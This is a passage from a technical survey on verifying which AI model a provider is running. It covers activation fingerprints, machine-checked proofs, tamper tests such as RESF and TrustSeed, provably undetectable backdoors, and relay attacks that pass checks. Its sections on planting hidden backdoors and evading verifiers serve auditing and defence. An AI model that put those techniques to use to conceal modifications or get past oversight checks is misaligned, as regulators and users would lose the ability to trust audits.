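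Unlike the ellipse signature, this provides evidence about imitation at level 4. But the evidence comes from one type of attack, in which the attacker had to guess what the reconstructor was like. Yao and Juarez expect the attack would probably succeed if the positions or the reconstructor leaked. They estimate that finding the 32 positions by trial and error would take at least about 100,000 queries to the verifier, which they consider impractical if the verifier limits access. Without a limit, 100,000 queries would take just over a day at one per second. The attacker would then have to find the correct order of the positions among about 10³⁵ possibilities.

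AuthPrint is less accurate when the model can produce many kinds of images. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text, the verifier wrongly accepted more than 80% of images from earlier versions when the prompts varied. With one fixed, detailed prompt, the rate fell below 5%. The verifier also accepted many images from a copy of StyleGAN2 quantised to 6 bits, even though quantisation had clearly worsened the model's score on a standard measure of image quality.

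## Claims of unclonability and what machine-checked proofs establish

AuthPrint works only while the verifier's secret stays hidden. Chip designers have a similar problem when they store a secret key in a device. One solution is the physical unclonable function (PUF), which uses random manufacturing differences in place of a stored key. In 2026, Anthony Coslett of Fall Risk AI published a series of papers applying this idea to AI models. In them, he makes strong claims about forgery and cites hundreds of machine-checked theorems.

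### Physical unclonable functions

The time a signal takes to pass through a given wire or transistor varies randomly between chips of the same design, by 5% or more, and the manufacturer can't control this. *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) proposed using this variation to recognise individual chips. The verifier sends the chip an input, called a challenge, and the response depends on how long signals take to travel through the circuit. During enrolment the verifier records many pairs of challenges and responses, and later checks whether the chip still gives the same responses.

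Gassend and colleagues define a PUF as a function, embodied in a physical device, that maps challenges to responses and has two properties. The device can evaluate the function quickly. An attacker who no longer has the device can learn almost nothing about the response to a randomly chosen challenge, even after measuring a number of other responses that grows polynomially with the size of the device. They call a PUF "manufacturer resistant" if even its maker can't feasibly produce two identical ones.

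They thought the most plausible attack was to build a mathematical model of the chip from its responses. Suppose a signal passes through two stages, and each bit of the challenge selects one of two wires in its stage. The signal takes 10.2 nanoseconds for challenge 00, 10.5 for 01 and 9.9 for 10. If the delays add up, switching the second wire adds 0.3 and switching the first subtracts 0.3, so challenge 11 must take 10.2. The attacker can predict this response without measuring it. With 64 stages there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ challenges, but 65 well-chosen measurements would let the attacker predict every response.

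Gassend and colleagues argued that real circuits would resist this attack, because delays don't add up exactly and the attacker's model would need errors of at most 0.01%. This kind of attack turned out to be practical against some later designs, so an attacker who can't copy a chip may still be able to imitate it. An arbiter PUF, for example, races two signals through the chip and reports only which one arrives first. According to IEEE's *Physical Unclonable Function*, machine-learning models trained on several thousand recorded pairs can predict an arbiter PUF's other responses with high accuracy. Li and Zhuang, in *Rethinking PUF Design for Scalable Edge AI*, also describe attackers who intercept pairs and train a model to replicate the chip's behaviour. Designers have responded by combining several arbiter PUFs or adding cryptography.

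### The Neural Network Identity series

The title of Coslett's first paper calls its model fingerprints "inference-time physical unclonable functions" (inference is the ordinary running of a trained model). By spring 2026 the series included 13 numbered papers, several technical notes and files of formal proofs. Coslett publishes them on Zenodo, an open repository that does not peer-review uploads, and lists four patent applications. Anyone can download the proof files and recheck them, but that would not repeat the measurements. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

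Fall Risk AI is also building products around the research. Its free tool, *Trustfall Lite*, computes the hashes of model files on a computer and compares them with a signed registry. According to its documentation, it does not verify which model is running. In the documentation's example, the tool finds 88 groups of model files and matches 8 to the registry. The other 80 are "unknown variants", which may simply be quantised or repackaged copies. A second product, Trustfall Deep, is meant to check the running model. Around May 2026, Coslett described it in a Hacker News profile (anthonycoslett) as a protocol still "in design".

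The public records on Zenodo summarise the results. *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (Coslett, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence, one of which is called "thermodynamic" although it has nothing to do with heat.

| Kind of evidence | What the verifier measures | What it is said to show | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Geometry of the activations | Which specific model is running | Little, unless the training damages the model |
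| Thermodynamic | Statistics of the logits | That the system is a genuine neural network | Nearly the same value for all 22 models tested |
| Functional | Patterns in the outputs seen through an API | Whether one model was copied from another | Moves towards a model it learns from, then fades with more training |

The structural fingerprint uses both the size and the direction of the activations at each token. Coslett reports that coarse features of a model's architecture do not predict the fingerprint. If that holds up, the fingerprint has an advantage over the curves in the Pangu dispute.

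Coslett argues that none of the three kinds of evidence can replace another, and supports this with a machine-checked proof. For example, if a measurement gives the same value for two models, no rule applied to that value can tell them apart, so a statistic that is nearly constant across 22 models can't identify any one of them. But the claim applies to the fingerprints, not to all the data they are computed from. A verifier who has the full last-layer activations and a trusted copy of the output matrix can compute the logits, and then use the logits to compute the other two kinds of evidence.

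Coslett also says that the tested properties of weight files do not contain the signal that identifies a running model. The file as a whole does contain the information needed to compute the fingerprint, because anyone with the weights and the right software can run the model and measure its activations.

### Why a model cannot be unclonable

The comparison with chips is partly sound. Both checks need a tolerance, because a chip's delays change with temperature and a model's activations change slightly with the hardware and batch size. Gassend and colleagues warn against using a challenge twice, because an attacker who saw the first exchange already knows the response. The same applies to a model check that always uses the same prompts.

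The comparison fails on copying. A chip's random variation is hard to reproduce because it is physical and nobody knows its exact values, while a model's weights are numbers in a file that any computer can copy exactly. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) address the risk that someone could clone a production machine's hardware and copy its neural network onto the clone. They tie the network's weights to the PUF of a particular chip, so the chip provides the protection. The design also changes how the model is stored and run, so it is not an observational check.

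"Unclonable" can therefore mean at most "hard to imitate without the weights". The definition of a PUF assumes an attacker who no longer has the device, whereas a provider at level 4 still has the genuine model. Models can't be manufacturer resistant either, since a developer can make a second copy in minutes. Both copies have the same activation fingerprint, apart from differences caused by their hardware or software, so the fingerprint can't show whether an answer came from the developer's own server or from a thief's.

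(Even for chips, "unclonable" needs some qualification. All About Circuits, a trade publication, reports that MIT researchers have found a way to give two chips the same fingerprint on purpose, so that they can authenticate each other without a server.)

Model weights are easy to copy, which also helps the verifier. A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can write a new prompt at any time and compute the correct response. With a PUF, the verifier can use only the challenge-response pairs recorded while it had the chip, and when these run out, someone may have to bring the chip back.

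### The evidence on imitation

*Beneath the Character* (Coslett, 2026), the fifth paper in the series, says that each model has a structural identity that is unique to it, invariant across all inputs and deployment conditions, and "provably impossible to forge". The first version appeared on March 8, 2026, and the description of the revised version keeps the same wording.

The claim is false as a general statement, because anyone with the weights can run the model and get the genuine fingerprint. The measurements in the paper's summary don't establish the narrower claim either. They cover 37 models from four architecture families, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 1.4%. That figure describes how stable a measurement is, but judging whether fingerprints are unique also requires knowing how far apart different models are. If one model's fingerprint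 were a single number with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 1.4, a verifier could easily distinguish it from a model at 150 but not from one at 101.

*The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity*, from a week later, describes the structural fingerprint much more cautiously as "inert under same-family direct targeting in the observed regime". "Direct targeting" presumably means training a model specifically to move its fingerprint towards another model's. The claim is that the fingerprint did not move appreciably when the target was a model from the same family, and it covers only the methods and amounts of training that Coslett tried.

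This is a useful result about level 3 if others can reproduce it, but it doesn't show what would happen with a target from another family, a better training method or a larger budget. Finlayson and colleagues at least estimated how the cost of the best known attack on their ellipse signature grows with model size. An attacker also may not need to train a model. A provider that reports its own activations can search for numbers that pass the check, as in the attack on SVIP without a secret.

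In the third paper, Coslett examined 72 checkpoints from distillation experiments, in which a "student" model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Under all 18 training procedures, the student's structural fingerprint stayed within the acceptance threshold of its original value, while its functional fingerprint moved up to 52% of the way towards the teacher's. The student therefore learned to answer more like the teacher without acquiring its structural fingerprint. However, a check with that threshold would still have accepted the students as the original models, even though their weights had changed.

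Coslett then tried to hide the teacher's functional trace during distillation. Training specifically to erase it worked at first, but the trace returned within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on new data removed it more effectively but made the model less capable.

Another experiment tested whether the student's functional fingerprint could be made to resemble that of a third model, the decoy. With a decoy from another family, the student moved 69.4% of the way towards it, while attempts with decoys from the same family failed badly. Coslett calls the apparent success a "spatial illusion". Distillation was already moving the student in a direction only 7.8 degrees away from the direction towards the decoy, so learning from the teacher also brought it closer to the decoy.

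That may well explain how the student came to resemble the decoy, but a verifier could still wrongly accept the student, whatever the cause of the resemblance. If the student had started at a distance of 10 from the decoy, it would have ended at about 3.1, and a check with a threshold of 4 would have accepted it. The result also depended heavily on which model the attacker imitated, so an average success rate for imitation could mislead.

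Coslett concludes that an attacker distilling a teacher model can't acquire its capabilities while also erasing or redirecting the trace, because "the geometry forbids it". The experiments show only that the methods tested failed, and another may still work.

### What a Coq proof certifies

Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant. The user writes definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof), a theorem and a proof, and the program checks that each step follows from what came before. This check is very reliable and catches gaps that human readers miss. But Coq doesn't check whether the axioms are true of any real system, or whether the definitions match their names.

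If we assume as an axiom that no two models have the same fingerprint, a short proof shows that any system with model X's fingerprint is model X. Coq would accept this proof even if some real models shared a fingerprint, because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the axiom.

The series often reports that its proofs contain "zero Admitted". Admitted is the Coq command for accepting a statement without finishing its proof, so its absence is a good sign. But a file with no Admitted can still contain axioms, which are also statements without proofs, so a reader needs to know which axioms each theorem uses. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an unrelated project that uses another proof assistant, handles this well. An independent checker confirms that its proofs rest on three axioms, none of which the project added. The project also distinguishes what it has proved from what is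 true by construction and what it has only tested.

Coslett's technical note *Gap Invariance* (2024) is short enough that readers can easily separate what it proves from what must be measured. Its recorded date is probably a mistake for 2026, since it builds on papers from that year. The note is about the gaps between a model's sorted logits, which the functional fingerprint uses. It proves five theorems from two axioms, OS1 and OS2, where OS probably stands for "order statistics", the values in a list after sorting.

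The main theorem is that the verifier gets the same gaps from logits as from logprobs. Each logit differs from its logprob by the same amount for every token, so that amount cancels when we subtract one logprob from another. In the first toy model, the logits 3, 1 and 0 have gaps of 2 and 1, and so do the logprobs −0.170, −2.170 and −3.170. Another theorem covers temperature. A temperature of 2 halves the logits, so the gaps become 1 and 0.5.

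A line or two of algebra proves all of this. The five theorems overlap, because converting logits to logprobs is one case of adding the same number to every logit. *Gap Invariance* rightly concludes that this conversion can't explain why a measurement through an API differs from one made with the weights. It lists the remaining possible causes as truncation, quantisation, incomplete coverage and a difference in the model itself.

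Those remaining causes matter more in practice. Many APIs return only a few logprobs or none, and a proof can't change that. The identity holds exactly for real numbers, but servers compute in floating point and may round the values again before sending them. The theorems also don't establish whether the gaps identify a model. Suppose another model gives "Paris" a logit of 0, "London" 1 and "Rome" 3. It answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", yet its sorted gaps are also 2 and 1. Only measurements on many models and prompts can show how often different models have similar gaps.

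The same distinction applies to the 352 theorems that *Beneath the Character* cites. Their number is little evidence of how hard a fingerprint is to forge. A proof of unforgeability would apply to real attackers only if its axioms described what those attackers can do, and somebody would have to test those axioms outside Coq.

### Three substitutions, three detections

In one of the technical notes, Coslett replaced the model behind a working endpoint in three scenarios. The usual controls did not detect the replacement, because the API key, the service's signed credentials, the health checks and the list of model files all remained valid in the scenarios where they applied. The structural fingerprint changed each time, and the system refused the request. A check took between 5.7 and 6.7 seconds on one A100, a data-centre GPU, with the model already loaded.

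The experiment shows that ordinary credentials can remain valid while the model changes. A single example is enough to prove this, and Coslett provides three. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that the fingerprint reliably detects substitution. With no misses in three trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 63%, as it was for TOPLOC's three substitutes. A check that missed half of all substitutions would still catch three out of three one time in eight.

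Coslett also reports no false accepts in a comparison of 23 models. The models form 253 pairs, but if we count each model as one trial, the upper bound on the false-accept rate is still about 12%. Apparently, none of the replacement models in the three scenarios was built to imitate the original's fingerprint, so this evidence covers levels 1 and 2.

### Naming the evidence behind a claim

The series' rules for reporting evidence may be its most useful part. Coslett says anyone making a claim about a model's identity must state which kind of evidence supports it. A company that has compared only outputs, for example, shouldn't claim to have verified the weights. This rule is sensible whether or not Coslett's fingerprints work.

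One of the papers also labels its results "proven" if there is a formal proof, "validated" if experiments support them, and "measured" if they are single observations. For example, a rescaling mistake reduced the fingerprint of a very small model to about 1.5 bits of range, yet the fingerprint still had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the reference. This happened only once, so "measured" is the right label. By the same standard, the resistance to imitation in *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* is at most "validated", and the word "provably" in the fifth paper is too strong.

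In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Glukhov goes further and argues that a model's identity is a convention rather than a property of the model. Matching behaviour on a finite set of tests doesn't settle whether two models are the same, because they could still differ on other inputs. Internal structure doesn't settle it either, because networks with different structures can compute the same function, as the toy model does when its two activations are swapped. Anyone who calls two models "the same" therefore has to specify in what respect, and Glukhov finds that people rarely do.

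If an identity check allows differences up to a threshold, A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. Suppose three versions of a model have fingerprints at 0, 20 and 40 on a line, and the threshold is 24. The second version passes as the first, and the third passes as the second, but the third fails against the first. A verifier who records a new reference after every accepted update could therefore approve a model that the original reference would have rejected. Keeping the original reference avoids this, as does requiring a fresh evaluation of the model for every new reference.

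## Which modifications a measurement reveals

A measurement is tamper-evident if modifying the model changes the measurement enough for the check to fail. A cryptographic hash of the weights is highly tamper-evident, since flipping one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. A continuous measurement, such as a list of activations or logprobs, usually changes only a little when the weights change a little. Rounding also makes the genuine model's measurements vary, so the verifier must accept small differences, and a small enough modification can pass.

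A verifier who can read the weights in use should therefore compare them exactly, but an exact match verifies only the weights. The forum post *the name is not the model* reports that different routes to the same model name produced different safety outcomes, probably because of a prompt or policy layer rather than different weights.

Perceptual hashing is a compromise that gives similar models similar hashes. Comparing these hashes requires a tolerance, as with any continuous measurement. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) combines statistics of the weights with a description of the network's structure, and adds a separate hash for locating the altered part. Its tests cover eight image-recognition networks.

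### The worst model inside the tolerance

A check that accepts a system when d(m, r) ≤ τ accepts every modified model whose measurement m lies within τ of the reference r. If m(θ) is the measurement of a model with weights θ, the damage a modification can do without failing the check is

W(τ) = max harm(θ), over all θ with d(m(θ), r) ≤ τ.

Experiments usually report a detection rate, the share of the modified models tested that fell outside the tolerance. Suppose a check rejects 99 of 100 modified models, and the one it accepts no longer refuses harmful requests. The detection rate is 99%, but an adversary who can try all 100 will use the one that passes.

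The first toy model shows how a harmful change can go undetected. On the sentence about France, its activations were (1, 1), and "Paris", "London" and "Rome" had logits of 3, 1 and 0. Suppose this is the verifier's only test prompt, and someone changes the weights for "Rome" from (1, −1) to (3, −3). The logit for "Rome" is still 3 − 3 = 0, so the measurement does not change. Another text, represented as (2, 2), produces the activations (2, 0). On that text, the original model had logits of 4, 2 and 2 and answered "Paris", but the modified model gives "Rome" a logit of 6 and answers "Rome".

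More test prompts would rule out this change. But a real model has billions of weights and a test might record only a few thousand numbers, which leaves many ways to change its weights with little effect on the results.

The size of a modification is also a poor guide to its effect. Quantising a model to 8 bits changes nearly all its weights but hardly affects its answers. In *TrustSeed*, Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) flipped one carefully chosen bit in GPT-2 Medium, a small older language model. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 37.7 to about 7 × 10⁴⁴.

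An attacker may not need to know the weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that picks its targets by the size and numerical precision of each block of stored numbers. It succeeded in 96% of runs on two compressed versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Its targets there appear to be the weights used for normalisation. SELF uses only query and key matrices, so it would not detect changes to normalisation weights.

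### Compression, fine-tuning and the removal of safety training

Whether a check catches a modification depends largely on which changes its designers wanted it to tolerate. *DiFR*'s activation check catches 4-bit weights, for example, whereas REEF and SELF are designed to accept pruned and fine-tuned copies.

*The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* reports that Coslett's structural fingerprint also changes little unless training damages the model. This is a weakness in a tamper test, because someone could teach a model harmful behaviour without otherwise damaging it.

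*Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (Coslett, 2026) reports that the fingerprint detects the removal of safety training. In two model families, published versions that had lost their refusals differed from the originals by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times an instrument baseline. The baseline is presumably the variation between measurements of an unchanged model. If so, even the smallest change is easy to see in a comparison with the original, but it could still pass a check whose threshold allows for ordinary fine-tuning.

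*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* measures how well a model's activations separate harmful content from other content. In models without safety training, this separation largely collapses. The method classified 10 of 14 models correctly when the researchers set the threshold using only the other models. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Models with greater separation also tended to comply with fewer of 20 harmful requests, but the relationship was loose (correlation −0.55). This is weak evidence that the detector works, though the study does compare the measurement with the behaviour a safety auditor cares about.

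### RESF: choosing sensitive prompts

In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to detect tampering from a model's text output alone, using prompts whose answers are unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. The model's owner needs the weights to find these prompts. A trusted third party stores the prompts, and a verifier can then send them to the model through an ordinary API.

Let θ₀ be the genuine weights and Δ the change to them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence one answer provides, on average, that the model has changed. For a small Δ, the divergence on prompt x is

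KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F(x) Δ.

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to changes in each weight and each pair of weights. The owner doesn't know Δ in advance, so a good prompt makes F large overall. But F has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute.

Hu and colleagues therefore use the entropy of the next token, which is low when the model strongly prefers one token and high when it is undecided:

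H(x) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), S(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖.

S is the length of the gradient of H, so it measures how fast the entropy changes as the weights change. They show that a large S implies a large total sensitivity in F. But a prompt with high entropy also produces varied answers from the genuine model, which could cause false alarms. The search therefore maximises

J(x) = S(x) − λH(x),

where λ sets the penalty for unpredictability. The best prompts are those where the model is nearly certain of its next token but a small change to the weights would upset that certainty. Finding 100 of them for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about eight hours on two data-centre GPUs.

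The verifier sends a prompt up to 100 times, records the first token of each answer, and uses two rules to decide whether the model has changed. Under one rule, it checks for tokens that are not on the list of likely answers from enrolment. If those tokens have a combined probability of 0.1%, the genuine model has only about a 1% chance of producing one in its first ten answers, so the verifier treats one appearing that early as tampering.

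The other rule allows for a provider who has merely changed the temperature. If the recorded probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, another temperature turns them into

q(i) = p(i)^β / Σ p(j)^β.

Suppose the genuine model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature sets β to 2, and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature can make "Sure" more common than "Yes". From the 30th answer onwards, the verifier finds the β that best fits the answers so far, then applies a chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether counts match a set of probabilities.

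The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. An adapter adds small trained matrices to a model without changing its original weights. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on data in which 10% of the examples taught it to react to a trigger.

| Modification | Detected with one prompt | Detected with five prompts |
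|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 75–88% | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 50–73% | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 32–64% | 97.8–99.99% |
| Backdoor, all weights | 76–89% | over 99.9% |
| Backdoor, adapter | 35–55% | 96.4–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 38–82% | 97.0–99.99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 62–86% | over 99.9% |
| Replacement by another model | 64–93% | over 99.9% |
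| False alarms on the genuine model | 0.2–1.5% | 0.01–0.5% |

Optimising the prompts makes detection much more likely. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same test detected a backdoor in all the weights 89% of the time with an optimised prompt and 24% of the time with an ordinary one. After only ten steps of training on poisoned data, one optimised prompt detected the modified model 38% of the time and five prompts detected it 98.8% of the time.

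The results for five prompts are harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they combine the answers. For Mistral 7B with a fine-tuned adapter, one prompt raises an alarm 32% of the time. If the prompts were independent and one alarm were enough, five prompts would detect the change about 85% of the time, and false alarms would rise from 0.24% to about 1.2%. The reported figures are 97.8% and 0.01%, so the combined test must use the answers in some other way.

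Two of their theoretical claims also need correction. They claim that the genuine model picks a token other than its most likely one with probability at most H/log|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. But if the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, H is 0.325, and with 150,000 tokens the limit is 2.7%, while the true probability is 10%. They also claim that any change to the weights, up to a certain size, lowers the most likely token's probability in proportion to S. This can't hold for every change, because the toy modification to "Rome" left all the probabilities on the test prompt unchanged. The measured rates don't depend on either claim, but without the second there is no protection against an adversary who chooses Δ.

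None of the modifications in the table was an attempt to evade the test, so RESF's evidence covers levels 1 and 2. A provider who knew the prompts could try to keep the model's answers to them fixed while changing the rest of the model. A provider could also easily recognise the original prompts because they look like gibberish, with a perplexity of about 5,729 versus 22 for natural text. Embedding them in ordinary text lowered the perplexity to 32.

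### TrustSeed: testing models on edge devices

A company that puts language models on edge devices, such as phones or shop terminals, often owns the models and can require the device to provide more than the model's text output. TrustSeed requires the device to have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that an attacker who controls the rest of the device can't read or alter. The verifier sends the TEE a random token and a secret seed. The TEE uses the seed to alter about 700 weights, and the device runs the model once on the token. The TEE then hashes the last layer's activations and the output probabilities, and restores the original weights. The verifier does the same with a trusted copy and compares the hashes.

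TrustSeed is not strictly an observational check, because it temporarily changes the model's weights. The changes are meant to stop an attacker from using the genuine model to compute answers in advance. An attacker who intercepted the altered weights could still try to apply the same changes to a clean copy, but Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that this would take too long to meet the deadline.

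| Modification | Effect on the model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One random bit (RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium) | not measured | about 70% |
| Seven random bits (RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium) | not measured | 100% |
| One chosen bit (GPT-2 Medium) | perplexity from 37.7 to 7 × 10⁴⁴ | detected |
| Three chosen bits (RoBERTa) | accuracy from 94% to 50% | detected |
| Backdoor in 2% of weights (GPT-2 XL) | trigger always works, normal accuracy unchanged | detected |

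The two results for random flips, each from 1,000 trials, are consistent with each other. If each flip goes unnoticed 30% of the time, seven independent flips all go unnoticed with probability 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%. Some flips may go unnoticed because a test on one token doesn't use every weight. For example, many models store a separate vector for each input token, and the test uses only one of them.

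On a desktop computer with a good GPU, TrustSeed was up to 127 times faster than hashing the whole model, but a full hash would catch the flips that TrustSeed missed. TrustSeed also requires floating-point results to match exactly, so it suits a fleet of identical devices better than a cloud provider with several types of GPU. The largest model tested had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests used standard attacks that were not designed to preserve the activations.

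### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A test's success at catching known backdoors is weak evidence that it can catch ones designed to escape detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

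Their first result covers black-box tests, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. It works for any model and uses digital signatures. The company adds a small circuit that checks whether part of each application, such as the last digits of the amounts, is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the circuit overrides the model and approves the loan. Otherwise the circuit does nothing. If one in 2¹²⁸ inputs carried a valid signature, an auditor who tried a billion billion random inputs would have about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of finding one.

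The proof covers every efficient strategy. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. Even an auditor with the original model for comparison can't find an input on which the two differ. However, the circuit is in the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who examines the weights. A later implementation for image classifiers, *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), found that checking the signatures added considerable computing time.

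For white-box tests, the auditor receives all the weights and even the training data. This is a stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, an auditor with the weights can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for simple networks with one hidden layer. In one of these, the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and the model decides by the sign of

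Σ w(i) cos(2π(g(i)·x + b(i))).

Here g(i) is a row of random weights, b(i) is a random offset and w(i) is a trained weight. The company draws the rows so that, for a secret vector k, every product g(i)·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose two cosines are 0.81 and −0.31, with trained weights of 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 1.31, so the model approves the loan. If someone adds k to the input, the sum becomes about −1.31 and the model rejects the loan.

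Without k, the rows look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the difference would require solving lattice problems that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A similar result for another simple type of network relies on the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in the random numbers, so proof of correct training doesn't help unless it also covers those numbers.

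This construction has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get k. People without the key can also find alterations at least as effective as the backdoor's, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

### Extensions to larger models

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box guarantee to deep networks whose first layer compresses an input of n numbers into m numbers with a fixed random matrix, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. To plant a backdoor, the trainer chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z, so that inputs x and x + z produce almost the same output even when the model should distinguish them. Honestly trained models contain such vectors too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The statistical difference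 between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so when m is much smaller than n, even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart.

They point out that z could also prove who trained a model, since only the trainer can supply it and a verifier can check it with just two queries. But the trainer must plan for this before training, so it is not an observational check.

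Language models are harder to cover. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, work by Kalavasis and colleagues covers some of them through obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable while preserving what it does. The method is far too inefficient for practical use. A construction by Draguns and colleagues hides a trigger in a language model so that no efficient search can find it, even with access to the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), hiding the trigger this way doesn't make the backdoor's presence fully undetectable.

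In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on already trained image classifiers. It adds random noise to part of the later layers and hides in that noise a faint pattern that a trigger in the image activates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, while normal accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that distinguishing noise with the pattern from noise alone is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint direction involving only a few coordinates in random data.

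Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is with a noisy version of the model, not with the original. A verifier who has the original weights will see that the model has changed. But if the verifier accepts noise of that size as harmless, no efficient test on the weights can distinguish the harmless noise from the backdoor. The proof shows that more careful inspection won't solve this tolerance problem, so the verifier has to require a closer match to the original weights.

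### When these results limit an identity check

The white-box theorems apply to an auditor who receives one model and must decide whether it came from honest or dishonest training. An identity check can avoid that problem if the verifier has trusted weights from before the tampering and can read the weights now in use. An exact comparison then reveals any change, however well someone has hidden its purpose. Eggen and colleagues limit their attack to cases where no clean model is available. The attack changes only the output layer's weights, so comparing that layer would expose it.

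A verifier who sees only outputs has no such protection. Under the black-box theorem, a provider at level 4 could add the signature circuit after enrolment, and every answer the verifier receives would still match the reference. Logprobs wouldn't help, since the circuit need not affect them until a valid signature arrives. The theorem doesn't cover activations, which might reveal the circuit if the measurement includes the layers that contain it. Nobody appears to have tested RESF or TrustSeed against this kind of backdoor.

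An identity check can only reveal changes made after enrolment, when the verifier records the reference. If the developer or a training contractor planted the backdoor earlier, the reference describes the backdoored model, and every later check, even an exact hash, will correctly report that the model hasn't changed. A check can show that the model a regulator approved is still running, but not that the regulator was right to approve it.

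### Designing a tamper test

Anyone who wants to know what a check misses should set the threshold from honest runs, then give the threshold and the measuring method to people who did not design the check and ask them to build the most harmful model that still passes. For RESF, they might fine-tune a backdoor into the model while penalising any change in its answers to the test prompts. If the real prompts need to stay secret, the attackers can practise on others generated in the same way.

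For each modification, the results should include the size of the change to the weights, the distance of the measurement from the reference and the effect on behaviour. TrustSeed's results include some of this information, enough to show that one flipped bit can ruin a model. In their main results, Hu and colleagues report how often they detected each poisoned model but not how well its backdoor worked. The effect on behaviour matters because missing a modification that makes a model obey harmful requests could make the check useless for a safety regulator, while missing one that does nothing is unimportant.

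The attackers should plant their own backdoors, because knowing the trigger lets them measure the harm. An evaluator given someone else's finished model may be unable to find the trigger. The worst model the attackers find gives only a lower limit on W(τ), since a more skilled or better-funded team might find a worse one. The designers should therefore publish the number of attempts and the computing budget alongside that limit.

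## Providers that keep the genuine model to answer the check

A provider that still has the genuine model can run it whenever the verifier asks and give everyone else a cheaper or altered one. This is a relay, and it can pass even a perfectly accurate check without forging a measurement, because the verifier is measuring the right model.

Cai and colleagues describe relays under the name "benchmark evasion" in their audit of model substitution in commercial APIs. A provider that spots a likely test, such as a well-known benchmark question, sends it to the genuine model and can return that model's logprobs along with the answer. This adds very little to the provider's computing bill. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run as the genuine model and one query in 1,000 is a test, the bill rises from 20% to 20.08% of what an honest provider pays, plus the cost of keeping a genuine copy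 ready.

A reseller without the weights can forward the verifier's queries to the developer's API. This is enough to pass any check based on text or on the logprobs that the API returns, but only someone with the weights can supply activations.

### Why a more accurate measurement doesn't help

A check accepts the system if d(m, r) ≤ τ. In a relay, the measurement m comes from the genuine weights, so it varies in the same way as an honest provider's measurements. If α is the false-reject rate, then

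Pr(accept | relay) = Pr(accept | honest) = 1 − α.

A check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest measurements also rejects 1% of relayed ones. The two rates stay equal when a stricter threshold raises them or a more precise instrument lowers them.

Accurate measurement helps at level 3, where an adversary without the genuine weights has to approximate the measurement. The smaller the tolerance, the better and more expensive the approximation must be, which is why Finlayson and colleagues' estimates of the cost of recovering an ellipsoid are useful. At level 4, the genuine model answers the check, so there is no approximation error to detect. A secret held by the verifier, as in AuthPrint, doesn't stop a relay either, because the genuine model's outputs pass whatever the secret is. A level 4 check depends on whether the provider can tell when someone is measuring.

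### Activations from the provider's own software

In an activation check, the provider's software computes the activations and sends them to the verifier. A provider at level 4 controls that software, so the check isn't necessarily harder to cheat just because activations come from inside the model.

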